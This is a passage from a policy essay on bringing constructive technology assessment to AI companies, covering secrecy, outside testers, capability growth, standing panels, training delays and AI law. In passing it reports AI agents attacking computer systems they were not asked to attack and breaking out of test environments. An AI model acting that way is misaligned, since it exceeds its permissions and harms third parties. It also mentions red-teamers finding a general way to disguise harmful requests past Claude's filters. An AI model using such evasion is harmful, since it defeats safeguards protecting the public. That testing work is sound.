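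CTA is fairly safe from antitrust objections because its participants do not have to agree. If engineers from Anthropic and Google hear the same psychiatric nurse explain how an AI system's memory can trap a patient, and each company then makes its own decision, there is no joint restraint. The risk would increase if the engineers told each other their release dates or wrote minimum standards together, as the protein group did. An organiser could avoid most of this risk by having a lawyer present, or by meeting each company separately and carrying general lessons between them. Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it is not a good reason for a company to refuse to meet patients.

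The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global effort to slow it. The plaintiffs treat this as an early sign of coordination, but it is better evidence that these employees did not believe their own companies would act alone on a warning if doing so meant a long delay.

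### Different reasons for secrecy

Companies keep things from outsiders for at least three reasons, and each one justifies a different amount of secrecy.

Trade secrets are information that would help a competitor, such as the mixture of training data, the design of rewards and the date of the next release. They lose value quickly, because a two-year-old training recipe is of little use to a rival. A confidentiality agreement that expires would usually protect them well enough.

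Security secrets, such as where a company stores a model's weights and who can open the files, help a thief or an intruder. They stay sensitive for as long as those arrangements are in place, but hardly anyone in a CTA workshop would need them.

Dangerous knowledge, such as a method for making a pathogen more infectious, helps somebody do harm wherever it came from, and it may never become safe to publish. Having each participant agree to keep it secret is also poor protection, since one careless person can release it permanently.

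An adviser on controlling partners who joins a meeting about an assistant's memory needs to know what the assistant stores, who can retrieve it and when the company will finalize the design. She doesn't need any of the dangerous knowledge. The information she needs is at most a trade secret, and some of it will be obvious to any user after the launch. Developers tend to cite safety or security as reasons to withhold all of it, and an outsider who has seen none of it is badly placed to argue.

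The best measure of how much the companies publish is an academic index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of their data to the effects of their models after release. The average was about 41, compared with 37 in the first edition in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index. The seven companies in the middle, among them Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing they used, and how people use their models and with what effects.

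Part of the fall since 2024 occurred because the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. The drop in companies' cooperation is harder to attribute to those changes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, states that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report about themselves in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped, so the researchers had to compile the reports on them. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the top two places to the bottom two.

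Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency. In support of this, companies that sell to other businesses received on average about five times as many points as the other companies for disclosing what went into their models. Business customers often have their own lawyers and regulators, and they ask where the data came from. IBM also has less of a technical lead to protect than OpenAI, so it probably has less to lose by being open.

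The index measures what companies publish, so a company could score well without listening to anyone. Still, some of its indicators cover things a CTA organiser would want to know, such as which models the company plans next and how it organises the staff who build them. To invite people at the right time, an organiser needs to know when the next training run begins and who decides what goes into it.

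### The withheld weaknesses in cryptography

The hardest test for anyone who wants more openness is a recent discovery about the cryptography that protects the internet. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the vulnerable methods and are not publishing how or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

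The companies are plainly right to keep the methods secret, and no CTA organiser should ask to see them. If the companies published an attack, every bank or hospital that still relied on the old cryptography would be exposed at once, and none could replace it in a week.

But most of the decisions that affected other people did not require knowledge of the attack. The companies had to decide whom to tell first, how long to wait before warning everyone else, and which safeguards to put on models that might find more flaws. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Hospital networks and foreign central banks also had a lot at stake, and they could have explained, without learning any mathematics, how long they need to replace their cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to the new standards to take several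 more years, and now intend to finish it in the first half of 2027. A public hospital with forty old systems and two technicians will not manage that, and it would have been useful for someone in those discussions to say so.

Consulting more people does raise the risk of a harmful leak, since attackers who learn only that a weakness exists still know where their efforts might succeed. Consulting more than a few trusted representatives, perhaps chosen through the national cybersecurity agencies, would probably have made a leak too likely.

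Withholding the dates of discovery is harder to defend. The dates might help an attacker work out how capable a model has to be to find such flaws. But outsiders need them to know how long the companies and the government waited before telling the public, and to judge whether that wait was reasonable. An independent reviewer could be given the dates and publish a judgment on the wait without disclosing them.

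Software security has a custom that partly addresses the problem of secrecy. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, then publishes after a fixed period, which is 90 days at Google's Project Zero. The maker has time to repair the product but cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely. A mathematical weakness has no single maker to repair it, so the period would have to be much longer. The principle that secrecy should have an end date would still suit most of what AI companies keep secret.

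### What outside testers get to see

Some outsiders already see models before the public does. They are mostly specialists in dangerous capabilities, from government institutes or small non-profits.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has tested models on similar voluntary terms. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking and software development. The US institute also tried to get around the model's safeguards and mostly succeeded. The two institutes gave Anthropic the results before the release and published them about a month after it, noting that their time and resources had been limited.

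METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 in the spring of 2025. It warned that it had used only simple methods to draw out the model's abilities and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. For GPT-5 that summer, OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning, most of which users do not see, and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In exchange, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this requirement and wrote that it had not applied to its other published reports.

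So more access came with less freedom to speak. The testers had much better access than ordinary users have ever had, but they arrived long after the developer had chosen the data and finished pretraining. Their job was to find out whether a model was dangerous, not whether building it was a good idea. Wan and colleagues also found that only some companies let third parties test models before release.

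Outside testers have nevertheless changed designs. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had given the British and American institutes several versions of the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with weapons, including unprotected ones, along with internal documents and scores. The testers found a general way to disguise harmful requests so that they got past the filters, and Anthropic restructured its protection instead of fixing only that flaw. The testers had time, documents and direct contact with the engineers, as the more successful Dutch and French participants did, and Anthropic badly wanted the filters to work.

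In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to going further, with what he calls embedded evaluators. A team from an organisation such as METR would have "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November Anthropic had begun to work with such evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

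This arrangement is the closest any AI company has come to letting outsiders observe how it makes a model. Much will depend on whether the evaluators can publish without approval and who can end the arrangement. A company can usually withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, which is one argument for legal rules. The evaluators also don't bring in patients, teachers or users, so they add oversight of the company but don't broaden its design process in Schot's sense.

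### Insertion under a confidentiality agreement

An embedded evaluator would be in a similar position to a CTA analyst who practises insertion, but a company that wants both should hire different people. An engineer with private doubts about a feature might share them with an analyst who is collecting ideas for a workshop, but not with an evaluator who writes incident reports.

An analyst who only wanted to influence engineers from within could do so under almost any agreement, because the questions that Fisher's students asked in laboratories work just as well if the students never repeat the answers outside.

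But a CTA analyst also has to carry knowledge between people. Van Merkerk used what interviewees told him to decide whom to invite. An analyst who has signed a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI could not mention its plans to a patients' group, and Google would hesitate to let the same analyst in. The analyst would then be inserted in one company rather than in the whole field, and only that company would learn much.

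Certain terms would reduce the damage. The agreement could list what is secret, set a date on which each secret expires, and leave the analyst free to repeat everything else. The company could have, say, two weeks to check a draft for secrets, but no right to change the conclusions. If the company ended the arrangement, the analyst could announce that publicly. University researchers often negotiate similar terms with drug companies.

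Scenarios also let an analyst use confidential knowledge without disclosing it. An analyst who learns that a company plans to train on users' remembered conversations could write three stories about an invented company facing the same choice. Patients and nurses could discuss the stories in detail, and the engineers in the room would recognise their own problem. The stories have to be specific enough to discuss, but not so accurate that they reveal the company's plan.

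Even a generous agreement excludes people who have not signed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and a safe harbour for outside evaluators, an assurance that companies will not punish them for testing a model in good faith. (Bommasani also co-wrote the transparency index, so the two findings are not independent.) A safe harbour would let critics study a model after release without the company's permission, but they would still not know what the company is planning next.

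### Staff who leave

Employees have better access than any analyst, and some share the critics' worries. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

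Two resignations cannot show that insiders have no influence. People who win an argument inside a company rarely resign or tell reporters about it, so the public hears mostly from those who lost. At Anthropic, at least, a senior employee could speak publicly about extreme risk without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on aligning AI with human intentions, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade.

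The resignations show that some well-placed people came to think they could do more from outside. Robinson's case is the more worrying for CTA, because outsiders learn much of what they know about OpenAI's models from its safety reports, and Robinson, who was in charge of writing them, did not trust the culture that produced them. Coxon's departure helped bring public attention to the risks of AI. Amodei called for a slowdown in the same month, although he gave other reasons, mainly the growing role of AI in building its successors and an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they were not asked to attack.

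The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that members of an organisation can either complain or leave, and that complaints carry more weight when leaving is a credible threat. AI researchers can credibly threaten to leave because they are expensive and hard to replace, but they lose this bargaining power once they go. They also cannot always speak freely afterwards. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

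Former employees could still be valuable in a CTA workshop. They know how a training team makes decisions and which requests are harder to meet than they sound, and they have no product to defend. Their knowledge goes out of date within months, though, and a company might not want to join a workshop with someone who has just denounced it.

### Why a developer would agree, or refuse

A company that refuses to take part in constructive technology assessment loses little today. Investors don't ask whether it consulted teachers, and users can hardly tell. Companies do have reasons to agree, but these vary in strength.

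Product fit is the most reliable source of bargaining power, as the protein project and OpenAI's work with clinicians suggest. A developer has good reason to pay for advice when it concerns a product it already wants to sell.

Amodei believes that reputation matters more than outsiders assume. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that after a few such conversations those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. He has an interest in people believing this account, and it is hard to check, but it is plausible because these companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. Recruits who asked every employer how it involves the people its models affect might achieve more than a petition, though nothing suggests that many recruits ask this.

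A company that had consulted psychiatrists before launching a feature could use the minutes of the meeting in a liability case to show that it took care. But if it had been warned of a danger and launched the feature unchanged, an injured user's lawyers would use the same minutes against it. Company lawyers may therefore advise against holding the meeting or keeping a record, and a meeting without a record is of little use to anyone who later wants to check what changed. Participants could ask for a short public summary of the requests and the answers, which would worry lawyers less than full minutes and be harder to suppress.

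Outsiders have the most power when developers need them to gain trust. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to making a company's commitments verifiable. A company cannot verify itself, so it needs outsiders whom others believe, and they are useful to it only if they are free to publish bad news. This gives METR and the government institutes some leverage, because they can refuse to lend their names to an evaluation done on poor terms. Consumer associations and unions have credibility too, but developers have not yet needed it as much.

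Business customers probably have the most unused bargaining power. Hospitals, school systems and governments buy AI in bulk, and they can switch developers because several sell similar models. A group of hospitals could require, as a condition of purchase, that the developer's engineers meet patients twice a year and answer their requests in writing. This would cost the developer little compared with the value of a large contract. The hospitals' bargaining power would resemble the grower's in the vine trial, where INRA had to listen partly because it needed a grower's infected soil.

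Each of these motives weakens the more a requested change would cost the developer. Developers are glad to hear that an answer is clumsy, and may accept that a default setting is wrong. They have little reason to discuss with outsiders whether to build a more capable model at all, and the lawsuit gives them a reason not to discuss it with each other. The fifth premise holds for inexpensive changes and for those that customers demand, but largely fails for the rest.

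### Capture

Outsiders who gain access may come to see things as the company does, even without being bribed. An evaluator who spends a year with the staff will understand their constraints, come to like many of them, and hope to be invited to the next project. Small evaluation groups also recruit from the same pool as the developers. Kevin Klyman, a co-author of the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished all the scores. The team disclosed the move and had a colleague review Klyman's contributions. That was the right way to handle it, but the field is so small that such moves will be common.

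The Dutch analysts, whom NanoNed paid, faced the same danger. They had some protection because most were doctoral students and professors, who had to publish to get a degree or a promotion, and their examiners rewarded criticism. An analyst who works at an AI company under a confidentiality agreement has the opposite incentive, because publishing may end their access.

Analysts would be more independent if their pay came from a public research council or a fund to which every developer contributes, rather than directly from the company they study. Fixed terms would also help, because analysts would leave before they grew too comfortable and would not depend on a company to renew their contracts. University employment might matter most, because it gives them a career that does not depend on the companies. But as long as a developer can choose which analyst to admit, it will tend to pick someone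 agreeable, even if a fund pays for ten independent analysts.

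## Whether assessment can keep pace with AI development

The fourth premise for applying CTA to AI is that participants' results can reach the developer in time to be used. Even an analyst with full access to an AI company could deliver them too late. The Dutch lab-on-a-chip trial took about nine months. Whether a trial of that length would be fast enough for AI depends on how much a model changes in nine months and which decisions change with it.

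### How far models move in nine months

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate, if the best model had a time horizon of one hour when an organiser sent out workshop invitations, the best model at the last workshop nine months later would have a time horizon of about 5.7 hours.

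Other growth estimates are lower. In METR's original paper, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) put the doubling time at about seven months, which gives 2.4-fold growth over nine months. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which separately measures performance on unusual machine-learning problems, puts it at 4.8 months, or 3.7-fold growth. The growth rate seems fairly reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons of individual models were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

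Growth on this scale would make some of a workshop's conclusions outdated. Suppose a group meets in spring to discuss an assistant that can work alone for an hour. Its members will probably assume that the user is nearby and can check the result soon afterwards. By winter, the assistant may be able to work through the night with access to the user's email and bank account, when the user may not be awake to notice a mistake. The group would then need to revise its advice on when the assistant should ask permission.

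But a sixfold increase in task length does not mean a sixfold increase in effect on society, or even in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Performance in ordinary work also lags behind performance on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures that OpenAI published on its internal use of AI with an extrapolation of METR's trend. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gave the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about twelve minutes. Some of the difference may come from jobs that were impossible as described, but a gap this large suggests that workplaces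 change more slowly than test scores do.

Many design choices hardly depend on how long a model can work alone. If a company gives each account a single memory store, a couple who share a tablet can see each other's private information whether the model can work for one hour or six.

### Releases during one exercise

If van Merkerk had run his trial on ChatGPT twenty years later, from May 2025 to February 2026, OpenAI would have released o3-pro in June, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December while it was under way. The company had already released o3-mini in January, GPT-4.5 in February, and GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in April, bringing its total for 2025 to at least nine models. Participants interviewed in June would have described using GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed in August.

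Anthropic's releases in 2026 would have caused the same difficulty. An organiser who started with Claude Opus 4.6 in February would have finished in November, just as Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2. At least one other new model, Claude Fable 5.1, came out in between, and METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above it on tasks with checkable answers.

METR's evaluation also gives an idea of how much time outsiders have once a model is nearly ready. Its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, and it published them about seven weeks later, on 9 November. A CTA group that saw a model at that point would be too late to discuss pretraining, but seven weeks would be enough to change a default setting or a filter, and perhaps some of the model's conversational style.

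Some effects take longer to appear than a model stays in use. The Tennessee tutoring study followed students for two years, longer than GPT-4o was in use before OpenAI removed it. Faster workshops cannot solve this problem, because researchers would still have to wait through the school year to observe the effects on students.

### Choices that outlast a model

Many decisions that matter to the public change more slowly than models do, so the comparison with release dates overstates the problem. OpenAI first tested memory fourteen months before extending it to all past conversations, so a nine-month exercise that began with the first test would have ended five months before the extension. OpenAI released several models in that time, but the question of what an assistant should remember about a person stayed much the same. The Model Spec's ranking of businesses above users has also outlasted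 several generations of models.

Frequent releases also give participants more chances to influence design. Each round of post-training reopens some choices, so advice that comes too late for one model may be early enough for the next. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came out a month apart. Advice that came a week too late for GPT-5.1 would probably have been too late for GPT-5.2 as well, unless it was very simple, but it would have been early enough for a model released the following spring. A developer that treated each release as a new round of assessment would be following Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to undo.

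Repeated rounds of assessment do not help with training data or published weights, and they help less with features that users already depend on. They also require someone to invite the participants back.

### A calendar for the memory feature

Suppose a company starts designing the memory feature in January and launches it in June. The dates are invented, but the order in which the choices are settled is realistic.

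| Month | What the company decides | One-off exercise, nine months | Standing panel, with scenarios ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | How to divide the memory store, and where to keep it | Misses it: the organiser is still recruiting | In time: members discuss stories written the previous autumn |
| April | How to train the model to bring up what it remembers | Misses it: interviews have begun | In time: members meet the researchers who design the rewards |
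| June | Whether memory starts switched on | Misses it: the organiser is writing up scenarios | In time, if the panel meets in May |
| August | Whether to train the next model on remembered conversations | Misses it: the workshop is a month away | Misses it, unless the company announces the training run |
| October | How to adjust the model's use of memory after four months of complaints | In time: the workshop took place in September | In time: members bring cases from users |

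The slow exercise can influence only the last decision, which is also the easiest to change. It would still produce useful advice about when an assistant should mention an eating disorder. But the company would have decided how to structure the memory store seven months earlier, and the adviser on controlling partners would have the most to say about that choice.

The panel does better because somebody did the slow work beforehand. It could still fail in February if the company's engineers do not mention the feature until they have built it. Members will also discuss the wrong design if the organisers' scenarios assume short notes and the engineers decide to keep whole conversations. The scenarios may leave out the friend whose illness a user describes, so the panel needs time on its agenda for concerns they do not cover.

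### Standing panels and recurring choices

The Dutch trial took nine months, most of it spent waiting. Van Merkerk's 54 interviews lasted one to two hours each, for a total of at most 108 hours, or about fourteen working days. Each participant gave about one day in total. A team of four could finish the interviews in a week and might complete an exercise in six weeks. The team could not speed up the earlier insertion, but a standing panel's permanent staff would retain what they learned from one question to the next.

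Engineers' time would be harder to get than money, since the panel would need some of them for half a day just when they are busiest. Paying twelve members $500 a day for ten days a year would cost $60,000, and four staff might bring the total to something under $1 million. The founders of CTA wanted 1% of a technology programme's budget to go to assessment. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so 1% would cover the panel.

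Public bodies have run standing panels on fast-moving subjects. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the health service should pay for, set up a Citizens Council of thirty lay people in 2002. A lay panel could never have kept up with every new drug NICE assessed, so NICE asked the council about recurring questions, such as whether a patient's age should count. Members concluded that NICE should not value health more highly at some ages than at others, although age could matter where it affected how well a treatment worked. NICE drew on the council's reports in its guidance to the committees that judged individual drugs, so a discussion could affect decisions about drugs not yet invented.

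With every release, AI developers also have to decide again how long to keep conversations, whether to train on them, what to switch on by default, and how to withdraw the previous model. A panel that included some heavy users of GPT-4o could have spent two days on model withdrawal in the spring of 2025 without knowing anything about GPT-5. OpenAI would then have had advice ready in August about notice periods and continued access. Instead it worked out an answer in a few days while subscribers complained.

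Companies can evade general advice more easily than advice about a particular product. If a panel asks for "reasonable notice", the company will decide what is reasonable, so the panel would do better to ask for three months. Members who meet engineers every few weeks also learn to think like them, which makes meetings quicker but less useful. Replacing a third of the members each year would help. So would a list of people whom the organisers can consult on a single subject, because a regular panel is unlikely to include, for example, an adviser on controlling partners unless someone looks for one.

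### Simulated participants

Organisers could also save time by letting AI models write the scenarios or play the stakeholders. A model could draft fifty scenarios about memory in an hour, and many would be good enough to start a discussion. Organisers should probably use models for this drafting, since participants will soon notice a scenario that gets their own work wrong.

Some evidence also suggests that models can imitate particular people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The simulated answers matched the real ones 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. But this method required longer interviews than van Merkerk's.

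Simulations that aren't based on interviews do worse. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson found in 2025 that a model told to answer as a member of a particular group tended to sound like outsiders imagining that group, and that its answers varied less than real people's. A company that simulated a teenager with an eating disorder in this way might reproduce its own engineers' idea of her, the kind of assumption CTA is meant to correct.

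Models also seem weaker at the open-ended judgement a workshop calls for. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to invent new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving fast, though, so this weakness may not last.

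Better models would not solve the problem van Merkerk's insiders had when they spent an afternoon guessing what an absent insurer might think, because a simulated insurer's answers are also guesses, though well-informed ones. A real insurer can say what the company will pay for, leave with a different opinion of the technology, and call one of the chip makers a month later. A simulated patient also cannot complain to a newspaper that the developer ignored her. The developer chooses the model, the instructions and the number of attempts, so it can rerun the simulation until the simulated patients agree. Independent organisers could use simulation to identify people they have forgotten to invite, but they would still need those people to attend.

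### Planned delays

AI developers could slow down if assessment cannot keep pace. Anthropic announced a small slowdown at the end of November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model. He said no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader asked whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders cannot check.

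Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. It presents this as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the promise hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but now thought 85 would have been closer than 50.

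The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tried to work out what these measures would achieve. In its model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's researchers carry on with everything else in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait does more if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development:

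| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and the second row assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown, so it has no reason to exaggerate how much modest steps can achieve.

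Two or three days is a dismal result for somebody who fears a loss of control over AI, but a rather encouraging one for an organiser of CTA. A fast exercise would take about six weeks, and the weeks before pretraining are the only time to discuss the data before a model learns from it. If a delay of that length hardly slows the research, a company could accept one before every large run. Amodei may also be right that six weeks is a lot, since a company that is late with a product may lose customers even if its research is on schedule. Competitors could share this disadvantage by delaying together, but antitrust law makes that risky.

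The 14-day wait would do little to help a CTA group. It limits how Anthropic's own researchers use a new model but doesn't stop the company from selling it, so outsiders get no more time to consider the product. The training delay could have helped, but Amodei announced it when it was already under way, and the work he described was for security and alignment staff. For a panel to use the delay, the company would have had to tell it in October which choices about data were still open.

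Developers usually treat the date of a training run as a trade secret, so even the standing panel misses the August decision in the calendar. But Amodei has now said publicly that Anthropic means to start pretraining in January. A company that can publish the month of one run could give a dozen people under a confidentiality agreement two months' notice of the next run.

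## Influence on design compared with legal rules

Constructive technology assessment (CTA) probably needs some law behind it to influence AI companies at all, although few of the rules that legislators have passed or proposed would help it much. For example, no law requires Anthropic to tell a panel when its next training run begins. A legislature could pass one, but many critics of the industry would find that a strange use of its time when it could ban what is dangerous and skip the workshops. CTA is a poor alternative to regulation, though people easily mistake it for a gentler one because its founders disliked the habit of sponsoring a technology's development and regulating its application.

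### Rules on finished models

Most AI laws apply once a company offers a model to the public. By then pretraining is finished, and a regulator who finds a problem can do little except demand filters or forbid the release. Forbidding it is hard when the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars and a rival is about to launch something similar. If the company publishes the weights, the regulator cannot undo the release. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the early internet's first design choices constrained later ones for decades, and advised California to bring risk assessment into the design stage.

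Some harm also happens before release. Representative Sara Jacobs complained in November 2026 that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Sara Jacobs's office, 2026). A rule that applies only after release would not cover this harm.

Jacobs argued for legislation rather than more company workshops, on the grounds that "no industry gets to police itself". The record of public input into AI supports her, since no company has clearly given up a plan because participants objected. Input without legal force influences companies only until following it would require them to give something up.

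A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it is to rely on a company's good intentions, even when the company has a reputation for them. *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today. Hashim concluded that Anthropic had put business interests ahead of safety. That may be unfair, because a company can sincerely prefer a modest bill that has a chance of passing. But outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart, and neither could a CTA organiser who depends on the company's goodwill.

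The White House has so far preferred agreements to laws. On 3 December 2026 its AI task force and participating companies set deadlines under an accord that Semafor called "nonbinding" (quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, Political Wire, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and control standards and board reviews have January deadlines. A statute would have taken longer, but a company that hires an auditor voluntarily can also let the contract lapse.

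Companies can disregard a CTA workshop when profits are at stake, but they can also lobby against legislation. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt a written safety protocol, and to be able to shut a model down, before they began training it. The bill reached further into the design stage than any American AI law now in force. Several large AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The laws passed since then are modest and largely require what the industry already does, a pattern that the American think tank CSIS describes in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

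### Technology forcing

CTA's founders did not think of it as a substitute for law. *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* lists technology forcing as one of CTA's three general strategies. In technology forcing, a government demands, usually by statute, something that no existing product can do.

The classic case of a law changing design is older than CTA. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in new cars' exhaust by 90% within about five years, which no company knew how to do at a reasonable price. After a delay and some softening of the targets, carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most cars of the 1975 model year. The law worked, but because its targets applied to the exhaust, it led carmakers to adopt the device that Schot used as his example of what was wrong with regulation.

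The same could easily happen with AI. If a law says that a chatbot must not explain how to make a nerve agent, the easiest response is to add a filter that checks the conversation and blocks the answer, which leaves the model's knowledge of chemistry unchanged. A rule that required testing the model without filters would push developers towards changing the training data and tasks, as Moonshot did when it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. This matters most for downloadable models, because anyone who runs one can leave out the filter.

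A forcing rule for the memory feature might concern deletion. European data-protection law already gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but nobody has a cheap, reliable way to remove a person's conversations from a trained model. A regulator could announce that from 2029 any company that trains on users' conversations must be able to remove a user's conversations, and what the model learned from them, within a month of a request. Some companies would pay for research on removal. Others might stop training on conversations, which would also satisfy the rule. The regulator would not need to know in advance which response was better.

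Schot would not count such a rule as CTA if the state alone set its goal, which was the weakness of California's electric car quotas. Patients and people who advise on controlling partners could help choose the requirement for memory, and they would probably choose better than legislators who had never thought about a shared tablet. The rule would then add the pressure that their advice lacked.

Regulators can also force design changes without a new technology or a long deadline. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It returned four weeks later with a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training and an age check for new Italian users. That same week, OpenAI gave users everywhere a switch to keep their conversations out of training. One national regulator, enforcing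 a general law with no provisions specific to chatbots, had changed a worldwide product in less time than it takes to arrange most workshops. The changes were to settings, though, and left the model itself as it was.

### The rules in December 2026

A CTA organiser would want to know whether a rule affects a model while the developer is still designing it, and whether it gives anyone outside the company a say. By these tests, the current laws and proposals look like this:

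| Rule | Status | Effect on the design stage | Outsiders with a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Some: developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks | European Commission; outside evaluators under the code of practice |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Little: developers publish their own safety frameworks | None; the state receives reports |
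| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Little, as in California | None; the state receives reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Little | Independent auditors from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Little: no binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Indirect: a model needs approval before release | Federal regulator and independent verifiers |
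| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Strong: safety standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies |

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, and gave developers of models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025 concerned high-risk uses, such as hiring software, and did not change these dates.

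Companies can show that they comply with the European rules by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and published in July 2025. Its safety chapter asks them to assess risks at intervals during training as well as at the end, and usually to bring in outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. About a thousand people and organisations took part in the drafting, including civil society groups. People outside the companies have therefore had far more say over the European rules than over any European or American model.

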